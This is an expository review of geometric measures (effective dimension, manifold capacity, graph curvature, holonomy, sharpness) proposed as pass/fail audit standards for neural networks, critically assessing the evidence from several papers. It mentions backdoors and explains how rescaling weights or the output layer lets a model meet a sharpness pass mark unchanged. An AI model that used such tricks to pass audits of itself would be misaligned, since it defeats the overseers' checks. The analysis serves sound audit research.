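# Auditing neural networks with geometric measures: how a diagnostic becomes a pass/fail standard

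## What a geometric audit measures and what a pass mark adds

A geometric audit examines a trained neural network using quantities computed from its internals, such as the number of dimensions its internal activity fills or how much its error changes when the trained weights are altered slightly. Researchers devised most of these quantities to understand how networks learn. Some researchers now propose using them as pass/fail tests with a fixed threshold. Most of the evidence for such tests comes from small models and recent preprints.

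Auditors look inside a network because its outputs can mislead. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) trained one image classifier on correct labels and another on data with 10% wrong labels, then crafted a test set of 100 images on which both scored 90%. On the full test set, the first scored 88% and the second 75%. A backdoor is even harder to notice from outside. An attacker plants a hidden trigger during training, and the model behaves normally on every input that lacks it. The target property of an audit is what the auditor wants to establish, for example that a model copes with new data or has no backdoor. The metric is the number the auditor computes. It is only a proxy for the target property, and it need not be a distance in the mathematical sense.

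### Activations, weights and the loss landscape

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. Each output of a layer comes from one unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is the neuron's activation. If N inputs go through a layer of D neurons, the activations fill a table of N rows and D columns, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines as the model's representation at that layer. Each row is a point in a space of D dimensions, so a thousand photographs become a cloud of a thousand points whose shape can be measured.

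The shape that activations form often mirrors the subject matter. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an introduction by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, gives the example of language models arranging the months of the year in a loop. Goodfire also trained a small model to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley, and the activations for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved them in a straight line between two points instead, the image became garbled or the car jumped. In this toy case, at least, the geometry matters to what the network does. Goodfire also claims that a full understanding of representations and computations would let people audit models with confidence, but this is still a hope.

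Other measures start from the weights. Training lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are on average over the training data. The loss landscape is like a map where each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss at that setting. A trained network sits near the bottom of a valley in this landscape. Some valleys are wide, while others are so narrow that a small change to the weights in some direction raises the loss a lot. Sharpness measures how much the loss rises after such a change.

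Geometric measures fall into two families, one for representations and one for the loss landscape, which differ in what an auditor needs in order to use them. A measure of representations describes one layer at a time and works on inputs without labels. Sharpness, which describes the loss landscape, concerns all the weights together and needs labelled data, normally the training set. Both require white-box access, meaning access to weights and activations as well as outputs, and partial access may not be enough. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied networks of four binary units using integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole. With one unit unrecorded, networks whose true values differed by as much as 1.13 bits, on a scale that ends at 1.21 bits, produced identical data, so more recording from the other three units would not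 have separated them.

### Invariance

Different weights can give a network the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue the transformations of the weights that leave the function unchanged. The simplest is to swap two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights. In a ReLU network, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. Transformers, the networks behind language models, allow still more freedom in the attention layers that relate words to one another. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes how these transformations divide all weight settings into classes, one for each function.

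An auditor will want the same verdict for two networks that differ only in how their neurons are numbered or scaled, which is why invariance matters. A metric m is invariant under a class of transformations if m(R) = m(φ(R)) for every representation R and every transformation φ in the class, and the same definition applies to weights. Such a metric is called a geometric invariant.

Plain sharpness fails the requirement even in a network with a single ReLU neuron. Suppose the incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Changing the incoming weight to 10 and the outgoing weight to 0.1 leaves the function unchanged. But adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight raises the output to 1.1 in the first version and to 2 in the second, so the second appears far sharper despite computing the same function. Tan and colleagues warn that rescaling in the other direction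 makes a sharp minimum look flat. The usual fix is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. Raising the outgoing weight by 10% gives an output of 1.1 in both versions.

Choosing which transformations a measure ignores means deciding which differences between models do not matter, and a measure can ignore too many. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that a measure for comparing representations should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but not every invertible linear map. Such maps can stretch one direction and squeeze another, and earlier authors had treated them as harmless because a following layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores all of these maps gives the same result for any two representations whose rank equals the number of inputs, which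 can happen when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. An auditor who probed a layer of 4,096 neurons with 1,000 images could then give every model the same score. They add that training depends on the relative scale of directions, and that this scale is consistent across networks trained from different starting points.

An auditor who wants the same verdict for the same function needs more than invariance under rotation. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Adding a neuron with zero outgoing weight to a network with one hidden layer leaves the function unchanged but gives the representation an extra column. Scaling up the new neuron's incoming weights can make that column dominate the geometry. In small ReLU networks for the XOR problem, this kind of change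 produced networks with identical functions and nearly uncorrelated geometries. The paper describes a geometry by the inner products between the responses to each pair of inputs. Rotation doesn't change these inner products, so the choice of coordinates can't explain the difference.

They also show that wider layers leave more room for such discrepancies, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. With high-dimensional inputs such as images, and no more probe inputs than input dimensions plus one, a wide enough ReLU network can in general come arbitrarily close to a perfect match or a perfect mismatch with any reference geometry. For 100 probe inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough. Under some conditions, picking the settings with the smallest sum of squared weights from each class restores uniqueness. These results are theoretical, cover networks with one hidden layer,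 and do not establish how often ordinary training produces such discrepancies.

Some audits target a network's mechanism, so they need a metric that can distinguish networks that compute the same function in different ways. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to 100% accuracy on the same task and computed, for each, the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Depending on the audit's purpose, these differences are either noise or what the audit should detect, and an auditor has to settle which before choosing a metric.

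### From a diagnostic to a verdict

A pass mark turns a diagnostic, which describes or ranks models, into a standard that passes or fails a single model. Geometric measures have mostly served as diagnostics. To validate them, researchers usually train many models, compute the measure on each, and check how well it correlates with some observed quality, as Tan and colleagues did with 1,152 image classifiers. A strong correlation justifies ranking models by the measure, but it doesn't determine what score a model needs to pass. Tan and colleagues add that these collections usually contain only honestly trained models, whereas a certification test must also work on models whose training went wrong, by accident or by design.

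They write the verdict as a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of a given model:

metric(w, D, r) ≤ τ

Here w stands for the model's weights, D for the data, r for the random seed that determines which data the computation draws, and τ for the pass mark. The model passes if the inequality holds. For a metric on which high values are good, the inequality is reversed. In this scheme the seed and the pass mark are public, and a provider can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that the inequality holds without revealing the training data.

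The predicate is undefined until its terms are fixed, and the notation doesn't show all of them. A representation exists only for a particular set of inputs at a particular layer, so the definition must specify both. It must also specify the number of inputs, whose importance the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues illustrates, and, for metrics that draw random batches of data, the seed and batch size. Tan and colleagues' metric, directional sharpness, perturbs the weights several times in succession and records how unsteady the sharpness is. Its rank correlation with the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.902 with batches of 16 images and 0.811 with batches of 8, so the metric's name alone doesn't identify a single measurement. The software matters too. The proof system behind Tan and colleagues' cost estimates stores numbers with 32 binary places after the point, while an ordinary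 run on a graphics processor uses floating-point arithmetic, so a model very close to τ could pass under one and fail under the other.

The law so far sets no value for the pass mark. He and colleagues' work on GPT-2-type language models shows how much a verdict can depend on that value. They counted the attention heads (parallel components of a layer) that a model needs to carry the answer to a grammatical task. A set of heads carries the answer if swapping their activations changes it with a success rate above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, models that differed only in their training seed needed either two or three heads. One model's count went from two to three and back over the second half of its training, while its accuracy did not change. A standard that allowed at most two heads would have passed that model, then failed it, then passed it again.

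### Four outcomes

Since the metric is a proxy, the verdict can be wrong in two ways.

| | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the target property | correct pass | false fail |
| Model lacks the target property | false pass | correct fail |

A single pass mark can produce both a false pass, which releases a faulty model, and a false fail, which holds back a sound one. Tan and colleagues imagine a provider who claims to have used sharpness-aware minimisation, a computationally intensive training method that seeks out flat valleys in the loss, but who used the standard method instead. They trained a model each way. The model trained with sharpness-aware minimisation generalised better, with a test loss that exceeded its training loss by 0.205, compared with 0.273 for the other. Yet it scored worse on a conventional sharpness measure, at 0.195 against 0.170. If an auditor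 regards a gap above 0.25 as a fault and sets the pass mark at 0.18, the faulty model passes and the sound one fails. On directional sharpness, the sound model scored 1.123 and the faulty one 5.711, so any pass mark between those scores classifies both correctly. This example covers only one pair of models, and its auditor sets the mark after seeing their scores, which an auditor applying a real standard could not do.

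A pass certifies a metric's value. Tan and colleagues state that their certificate verifies this value but does not prove the metric's link to generalisation.

### A proof of robustness is something else

"Certified geometric robustness" differs from a geometric audit because it concerns the geometry of the input image. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA present Super-DeepG, a tool that takes one image and a range of rotations, scalings, shears or translations, and tries to prove that the classifier's answer stays correct over the whole range. They have runway detection in mind, where a slight tilt of the camera must not change what the system recognises.

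For a rotation, the tool samples a few angles and fits two straight lines for each pixel, one below and one above the pixel's value as the angle changes. These bounds hold at the sampled angles but may not hold between them, so the tool computes an upper limit on how fast the pixel can change and shifts the lines outward by a margin that makes them hold at every angle. A verifier then carries the bounds through the network and checks that the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. On the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network classified 74% correctly without rotation, and the tool proved that the network classifies 65% correctly under every rotation of up to 10 degrees in either direction.

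If the mathematics and the software are sound, this method cannot produce a false pass for the stated property. It does produce false fails, because its bounds may be too loose to prove that the network is robust on an image even when it is. On handwritten digits, with rotations up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the images when it split the range into steps of 6 degrees and 98% for the same network with steps of 1 degree.

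The guarantee also applies to one image at a time and does not cover other disturbances. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) reports on brain-signal decoders whose accuracy dropped sharply under small adversarial changes to the input. Their certificates remained valid because they guaranteed limited output sensitivity, not accuracy.

A geometric audit covers properties for which no such proof is available, and it does so by setting a threshold on a proxy. This raises three questions that a proof of the property itself would not. The first is whether the metric tracks the target property, including in models that somebody trained badly or dishonestly. The second is where to set the pass mark. A stricter mark gives fewer false passes but more false fails, and the highest acceptable probability of failure, the risk limit δ, is a value judgement for an authority, not something one can measure. The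 third is whether a model can meet the mark without having the property. The idle neuron and the rescaled weights suggest that for some metrics it can.

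## Measuring the geometry of a model's internal representations

An auditor can compute many geometric metrics from a single model, without comparing it to another network. The simplest counts the dimensions that a layer's activations fill. Others describe how the activations of each class cluster, or how activations change direction as the input changes. These metrics are useful to an auditor only if they provide information that an ordinary accuracy test doesn't, and for most of them there is little evidence on whether they do.

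### Effective dimension

Activations rarely spread evenly over all the dimensions available to them. A layer of 512 neurons may produce a cloud of points that is long in ten directions and almost flat in the rest. Effective dimension puts a number on this. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, passes 2,000 images through a model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts each neuron's mean. The next step is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each neuron varies across the images and how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the cloud along its main directions, and the effective dimension is

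(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Researchers also call this the participation ratio. It equals 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates. The calculation needs no labels. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses the same ratio for activations and a second version for weight matrices. The second version replaces the eigenvalues with squared singular values and needs no inputs.

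Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling a layer's cloud of activations leaves its participation ratio unchanged, but rescaling a single neuron can change it. Suppose a layer has four ReLU neurons that vary independently, with variances 4, 1, 1 and 0. The participation ratio is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. Halving the first neuron's incoming weights and bias halves its activation, which reduces its variance from 4 to 1 and raises the ratio to 3²/3 = 3. If the neuron's outgoing weights are also doubled, the network computes the same function as before. Yet under a standard that requires a ratio of at least 2.5, the original version fails and the rescaled version passes.

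Preprocessing can remove this freedom. If the auditor divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation (leaving out the neuron that never varies), both versions score 3. But the score then depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the cloud before the division can change it. Full whitening, which stretches the cloud until its variance is the same in every direction, also removes this dependence but makes the metric useless, because every nonzero eigenvalue becomes 1 and the ratio just counts them.

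### Does a higher dimension mean a better model?

Yadav computed effective dimension for 52 image classifiers from 13 architecture families, all pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet images, the effective dimension of the final representation had a correlation of 0.499 with accuracy. Because model size affects both quantities, Yadav also computed a partial correlation that removes the effect of parameter count, and obtained 0.669. Effective dimension therefore accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy that model size leaves unexplained. The paper's headline figure of 0.75 comes from the same calculation with CIFAR-10 images as inputs.

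Anyone with labelled images can measure accuracy directly, which is more precise than estimating it from effective dimension. Effective dimension could help where labels are missing, or early in training. In 11 networks that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), effective dimension became a useful predictor of final accuracy around epoch 20, before accuracy had settled.

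A pass mark also requires knowing whether a higher or lower effective dimension is better, and the evidence on this is inconsistent. For eight text encoders that Yadav trained to classify sentiment, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy was −0.96. The most accurate had a dimension of 1.27 and the least accurate 4.43. Among the 52 image classifiers, the sign of the correlation depends on the layer. On ImageNet images, accuracy had a correlation of 0.576 with the largest dimension at any layer and −0.510 with the smallest. Effective dimension also varies within a single architecture. One ResNet-18 (a common image classifier with 18 layers) had a dimension of 4.1 and 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while another had a dimension of 9.8 and 86.8% accuracy.

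*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of pretraining followed by a simple classifier. It derives conditions under which low-dimensional representations help and others under which a task benefits from detailed, high-dimensional ones. If these results carry over to real networks, no single threshold for dimensionality will suit every task.

Yadav also claims in the abstract that effective dimension metrics predict the performance of 15 language models, but the study did not measure those models' accuracy. The reported correlation of 0.69 is between the final layer's effective dimension and the logarithm of its ratio to the first layer's. Both depend on the final layer's value, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The values would make an odd standard because OPT-125M, one of the smallest models, scored 40.7, while the much larger GPT2-XL scored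 4.2.

The other claim is that changes in geometry cause changes in accuracy. Adding noise to the activations of a ResNet-18 raised its effective dimension more than twentyfold, from 9.8 to 228.8, but lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Noise could cause both changes without either causing the other. Keeping only the 16 main directions out of 512 lowered the dimension to 8.8 and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

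### Manifold dimension as a marker of future failure

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues use "effective dimension" for a different quantity in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, a 2026 paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They borrow from medicine the idea of a marker, a number that an auditor can compute on familiar data as a warning of later failure. They work with class manifolds, the clouds of points that the images of each class form in the penultimate layer, just before the output.

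Their method, GLUE, measures how easily a flat boundary can separate these clouds. Imagine projecting the clouds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. Around some critical number of dimensions, the boundary stops separating them reliably. The number of classes divided by this critical number is the capacity α, which GLUE splits into three factors:

α = Ψ · (1 + R⁻²) / D

D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius, and the utility Ψ accounts for whatever else affects the capacity. Clouds with fewer dimensions or a smaller radius are easier to separate. Random subspaces favour no direction, so rotating or uniformly scaling the activations does not change the capacity, but stretching a single neuron's activations can. Unlike the participation ratio, this calculation needs class labels.

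To find out what the markers predict, Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight penalties, optimisers and random seeds. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The probe's accuracy indicates how well the representation transfers to classes the network was not trained on.

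Across 16 combinations of architecture, optimiser and training data, the correlation between effective manifold dimension and transfer accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 0.95. The correlation between test accuracy on the original task and transfer accuracy ranged from −0.96 to 0.76, so picking the most accurate network would sometimes have meant picking one of the worst for transfer. In this experiment, effective manifold dimension therefore provided information about transfer that test accuracy did not.

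The participation ratio was less reliable than GLUE's dimension. Its correlation with transfer accuracy was 0.24 for VGG19, an older image classifier, and 0.20 for EfficientNet-B0, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 for GLUE's dimension. A standard that required only the "effective dimension" would leave the auditor to choose between the two metrics. It would also have to state whether a high or low dimension indicates failure. One sentence on the conference poster says that a larger dimension does, but the plots and the discussion of "overcompression" show that networks with a low dimension transfer worse.

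Chou and colleagues also tested the geometric markers on 20 published architectures from the PyTorch library, each available with older (v1) and newer (v2) weights. They predicted which weights would transfer better to nine other image datasets. Choosing the weights with the better markers was right 73.02% of the time, while choosing those with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37.22% of the time. But v2 always has the higher ImageNet accuracy, so always choosing v1 would have been right about 63% of the time. The markers beat that rule by about ten percentage points. In 14 of the 15 pairs listed on the poster, v1 also has the higher manifold dimension, so much of the markers' success may reflect a general difference between the two sets of weights. An auditor who has labelled examples of the new task can also train the probe and measure transfer directly.

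### Nearest-neighbour graphs

A count of dimensions ignores how the points are connected. In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) build a graph from the points and look for signs of robustness under distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from the training data. Their calculation uses labelled data from the original task and proceeds as follows.

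1. Record each image's activations at one layer and scale them to a vector of length 1.
2. Within each class, join two images if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours, and give closer pairs a heavier edge.
3. Put the edge weights in a matrix W and each image's total edge weight on the diagonal of a matrix D, and form the normalised Laplacian L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
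4. Add up the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues of L, and average over the classes.

The result is Hazratian and Zia's measure of spectral complexity. For a connected graph, it equals the logarithm of the weighted number of spanning trees, after a correction for the edge weights at each point. A spanning tree is a way of linking all the points without forming a loop. They expect a robust model to have a low value, meaning that its classes form simple, coherent structures.

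Their second metric, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, is local. For an edge between images u and v, imagine a pile of sand spread over the neighbours of u, in proportion to the edge weights, and another over the neighbours of v. Let W₁ be the smallest average distance over which one must move the sand to turn one pile into the other, and d(u, v) the distance between the two images on the graph. The curvature of the edge is

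κ(u, v) = 1 − W₁ / d(u, v)

The curvature is 1 if the two neighbourhoods coincide, because no sand has to move, and negative if the sand must travel further than the distance from u to v. The metric averages the curvature over all edges and classes, and a high value should indicate robustness. Both metrics depend only on distances between unit-length vectors, so rotating the representations or scaling them uniformly changes neither. Halving one neuron's activations changes the distances and can change both metrics.

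Hazratian and Zia tested the metrics mainly on checkpoints of a ResNet-18, which are copies of the network saved at intervals as it trained on CIFAR-10. They used CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set with the same ten classes, as the shifted data. The rank correlation with accuracy on the shifted data was −0.88 for spectral complexity and +0.68 for curvature. Two simpler quantities correlated more strongly with that accuracy. The correlation was −0.91 for the average length of the activation vectors before scaling and +0.93 for anisotropy, a measure of how unevenly the activations spread over directions.

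The checkpoint with the lowest spectral complexity, epoch 199, had the highest accuracy on the shifted data, 89.75%. It was also the last checkpoint, so choosing the final model would have worked just as well. Selecting by curvature gave epoch 60, with 71.25% accuracy. Accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data usually rise together during training, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily over the same period will correlate with both. Hazratian and Zia do not control for accuracy on the original data, so their correlations cannot show that the graph provides any information beyond it.

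### Ranking checkpoints from source data alone

A follow-up paper, *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026), combines these metrics into one score for ranking checkpoints before anyone has seen the shifted data. It adds a measure of loops and fragments in the graphs, a measure of disagreement between complexity and curvature, and the product of those two. To choose each term's weight, the researchers alter the activations in ways that should not matter, such as rotation and mild noise, and in ways that destroy their structure, such as shuffling the features. They look for non-negative weights that keep the score nearly constant in the harmless cases and make it worsen in the destructive ones.

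On 21 checkpoints of one ResNet-18 training run, the score had a rank correlation of −0.945 with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, compared with −0.913 for spectral complexity alone. Choosing a checkpoint by either measure gave the same result. On artificially corrupted images, the score's correlation with accuracy weakened from −0.956 at the mildest of five corruption levels to −0.862 at the harshest, where robustness matters most.

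The score also cannot serve as a pass/fail metric in its present form, because Hazratian and colleagues express each ingredient relative to the mean and spread of the other checkpoints in the same family. A model on its own therefore has no score, and adding or removing other checkpoints can change the score of a model that has not changed. An authority could fix a permanent reference family, but Hazratian and colleagues do not test this.

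Evidence from other kinds of model is sparse. On five versions of ConvNeXt-T, a more recent image classifier, spectral complexity correlated at +0.90 with accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images. The correlation on ResNet-18 was negative, although Hazratian and colleagues describe the ConvNeXt-T result as a replication. Spectral complexity also correlated at 0.90 with ordinary accuracy, so there is no sign that it adds information beyond ordinary accuracy. On five language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, many of the metrics correlated strongly with accuracy on familiar examples, but less consistently with accuracy on examples designed to defeat shortcuts.

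Only one of their experiments separates geometry from training progress. They trained two networks to classify scientific papers from a citation graph, saved 21 checkpoints of each and tested them on papers from later years. They measured geometry with persistent homology, which tracks how clusters merge and loops appear as one links points at growing distances. The resulting metrics correlated with later-year accuracy at 0.96 and 0.94. After the researchers controlled for the training epoch and for accuracy on familiar data, the correlations fell to −0.29 and +0.37. Nearly all of the apparent signal arose because the metrics and accuracy both improved during training. Applying the same controls to the ResNet-18 run would show whether its correlation of −0.945 also depends on training progress.

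It is also unclear how much the class labels contribute. In the earlier paper, Hazratian and Zia report that shuffling the labels destroys or reverses the correlations, which they take as evidence that the metrics capture class structure. In the follow-up, the correlations largely persist after label shuffling and collapse only when the features or edges are scrambled.

### Holonomy

The metrics so far treat activations as a static set of points. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, instead follow activations along a path. In geometry, holonomy is the rotation an arrow undergoes when someone carries it around a closed loop without turning it relative to the surface. An arrow carried around a large triangle on a globe returns pointing in a new direction, whereas on a flat table it would return pointing the same way, so the rotation shows that the globe's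 surface is curved.

To apply this to a network, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis take a test image and generate 12 slight variations of it that form a small circle in the space of images. They standardise the activations using a pool of 2,048 images. For each step around the circle, they select the pool images closest to the midpoint of the step and look for the rotation that best aligns the neighbourhood at one end with the neighbourhood at the other. Multiplying the rotations around the circle gives a matrix H, and the metric is

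h = ‖H − I‖ / (2√p)

where p is the number of features and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 0 means no net rotation, and the maximum is 1.

Holonomy has the broadest invariance of the metrics described here. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis prove that, after full whitening, no invertible linear change to a layer's activations affects it. Halving a neuron's activations, which reversed the participation ratio's result, would therefore make no difference. Invariance this broad requires many more inputs than features, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues gave, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use a pool of inputs larger than their maximum of 1,024 features. In the main experiments, however, they standardise each feature separately, which corrects for the halved neuron but is not the full whitening that the proof assumes.

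A more serious problem is that the published formula, read literally, gives h = 0 for every network. It uses the same set of points for both ends of each step, and the rotation that best aligns a set of points with itself is no rotation. At the layer the researchers chose for their robustness tests, the averages for four training methods on CIFAR-10 range from 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, a circle of radius zero, which cannot contain any curvature, gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. Either the code differs from the formula or the numbers are mostly rounding error.

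Even taken at face value, the results suggest that holonomy adds little to what accuracy on clean images already predicts. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis trained 20 ResNet-18 networks, five with each of four training methods. Holonomy correlated at about 0.81 with accuracy on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors, and at −0.785 with accuracy on blurred or noisy images. A high value would therefore count for a model in an audit of resistance to attack and against it in an audit of resistance to blur and noise. When they controlled for accuracy on clean images, the correlations shrank to 0.22 and 0.28 for two kinds of attack, neither statistically significant, and to 0.03 for blur and noise.

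Adversarial training probably accounts for much of the raw correlation. The networks trained this way had the highest holonomy and by far the best accuracy under one attack, at 68%. But they classified only 12% of clean images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Much higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones suggests a fault in the training or the evaluation, so these networks are a weak basis for a claim about robustness.

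### How the settings change the value

A metric can rank models consistently even if its values shift with every technical choice, provided they all shift together, but such a shift can still change whether a model meets a fixed pass mark. Hazratian and Zia report how their metrics depend on the layer and the number of neighbours k. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis report several checks on networks that classify handwritten digits.

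| Metric | What changed | Effect on the value |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity (Hazratian and Zia) | k = 5, 10, 15 at one layer | −235, 499, 1,002 |
| Spectral complexity | layer, at k = 10 | 499 or 330 |
| Curvature | k = 5, 10, 15 at one layer | 0.042, −0.111, −0.133 |
| Curvature | layer, at k = 10 | −0.111 or −0.107 |
| Holonomy (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis) | pool of 1,000 or 8,000 images | 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ or 4.06 × 10⁻⁶ |
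| Holonomy | nine combinations of neighbour count and subspace size | range of 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Holonomy | separate neighbours for the two ends of a step | increase of 0.22 |

Both graph metrics change sign between k = 5 and k = 10. Hazratian and Zia say that the ordering of checkpoints stays the same despite such changes, which is enough for choosing among them, but a pass mark set for one value of k would be meaningless at another. The large positive values also cast doubt on the calculation. The eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian average at most 1, so spectral complexity cannot exceed the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. A value of 499 would require each class to fall into about 500 pieces on average. The code may have used a different matrix from the one in the paper, in which case a second laboratory following the written definition would get different numbers for the same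 model.

Holonomy depends on the choice of neighbours and subspace, but hardly on the size of the pool. Its range of 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ on handwritten digits is about four times the gap between the highest and lowest averages of the four training methods on CIFAR-10.

Yadav used 2,000 images throughout, and sample size can matter a great deal for the participation ratio. If the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution with a true ratio of R, a sample of m inputs gives roughly

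1 / (1/R + 1/m)

With a true ratio of 10, this comes to 9.95 for 2,000 images and 9.8 for 500, a negligible difference. But if a layer spread its activations evenly over 2,048 dimensions, the result would be about 1,012 for 2,000 images and 402 for 500. If a standard required a ratio of at least 500, the same model would pass when audited with 2,000 images and fail with 500.

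## Measuring how flat the loss is around the trained weights

Sharpness has far more evidence behind it than any of the representation metrics. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 candidate measures of generalisation on over 10,000 trained networks, as Cheng, Zhang and colleagues recount in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026). An auditor would use sharpness to predict the generalisation gap, the test loss minus the training loss. Researchers disagree about how well it predicts the gap, partly because they define sharpness differently.

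### Why flat minima might generalise better

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in training loss that anyone can cause by moving the weights a limited distance:

S(w) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [L(w + ε) − L(w)]

Here L is the training loss, w the trained weights, ε the change to them and ρ the radius, which whoever defines the test must choose. Many studies instead use the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction. When w is at a minimum of L and ρ is small, S(w) is roughly ρ²/2 times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Other studies use the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues.

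The intuitive argument for flat minima is that new data produce a slightly different loss landscape, and if the landscape shifts a little sideways, the loss stays low for a model in a wide valley but rises for one in a narrow valley. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) made another argument, based on simplicity. At a flat minimum, one can round the weights coarsely without hurting performance, so the model has a short description and should overfit less. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added the condition that the minimum should be equally flat for each parameter.

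Experiments then seemed to support the idea. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) credits Keskar and colleagues with observing in 2017 that training on larger batches tended to increase both sharpness and generalisation error. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flat minima, also improved test accuracy on many image tasks.

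### The rescaling problem

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that most definitions of flatness depend on how the network is parameterized. They used the rescaling described earlier, which multiplies the incoming weights θ₁ of a ReLU network with one hidden layer by a positive number α and divides the outgoing weights θ₂ by α. This leaves the function unchanged but divides the Hessian's block for θ₁ by α² and multiplies its block for θ₂ by α². They proved that wherever the Hessian is not zero, choosing α suitably can make its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

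The earlier network with a single neuron shows the size of the effect. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is the squared error (θ₁θ₂ − 1)². With θ₁ = α and θ₂ = 1/α the prediction is correct for every α, and the largest eigenvalue is

2(α² + 1/α²)

The sharpness is 4 when α is 1 and about 200 when α is 10. A provider whose training ended at α = 10 could rescale the weights to α = 1 and cut the model's sharpness about fiftyfold without changing any of its predictions. Rescaling cannot bring the sharpness below 4 in this example.

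Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region where the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues proved that in these networks the region has infinite volume around every minimum, as long as neither layer consists entirely of zeros. Measuring the volume therefore doesn't help an audit, because every model would get the same score.

### Measuring changes relative to the weights

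Magnitude-aware sharpness applies the usual fix, limiting each weight's change in proportion to its size:

S_mag(w) = max over ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ of [L(w + ε) − L(w)]

T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. In the single-neuron example, the corresponding curvature is the largest eigenvalue of THT, where H is the Hessian, and it equals 4 for every α. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) proved that this version stays the same when individual weights are rescaled without changing the function the network computes. They also checked that this covers the main rescalings in ResNets and vision transformers.

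Magnitude-aware sharpness is still affected by other changes to the weights. For example, multiplying the whole output layer by ten makes the model more confident but leaves its ranking of the classes unchanged. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the output layer drives both the loss and the magnitude-aware sharpness towards zero. A provider could therefore meet a pass mark without correcting any misclassified test images. Andriushchenko and colleagues test a remedy from earlier work, which divides the logits (the raw class scores) by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

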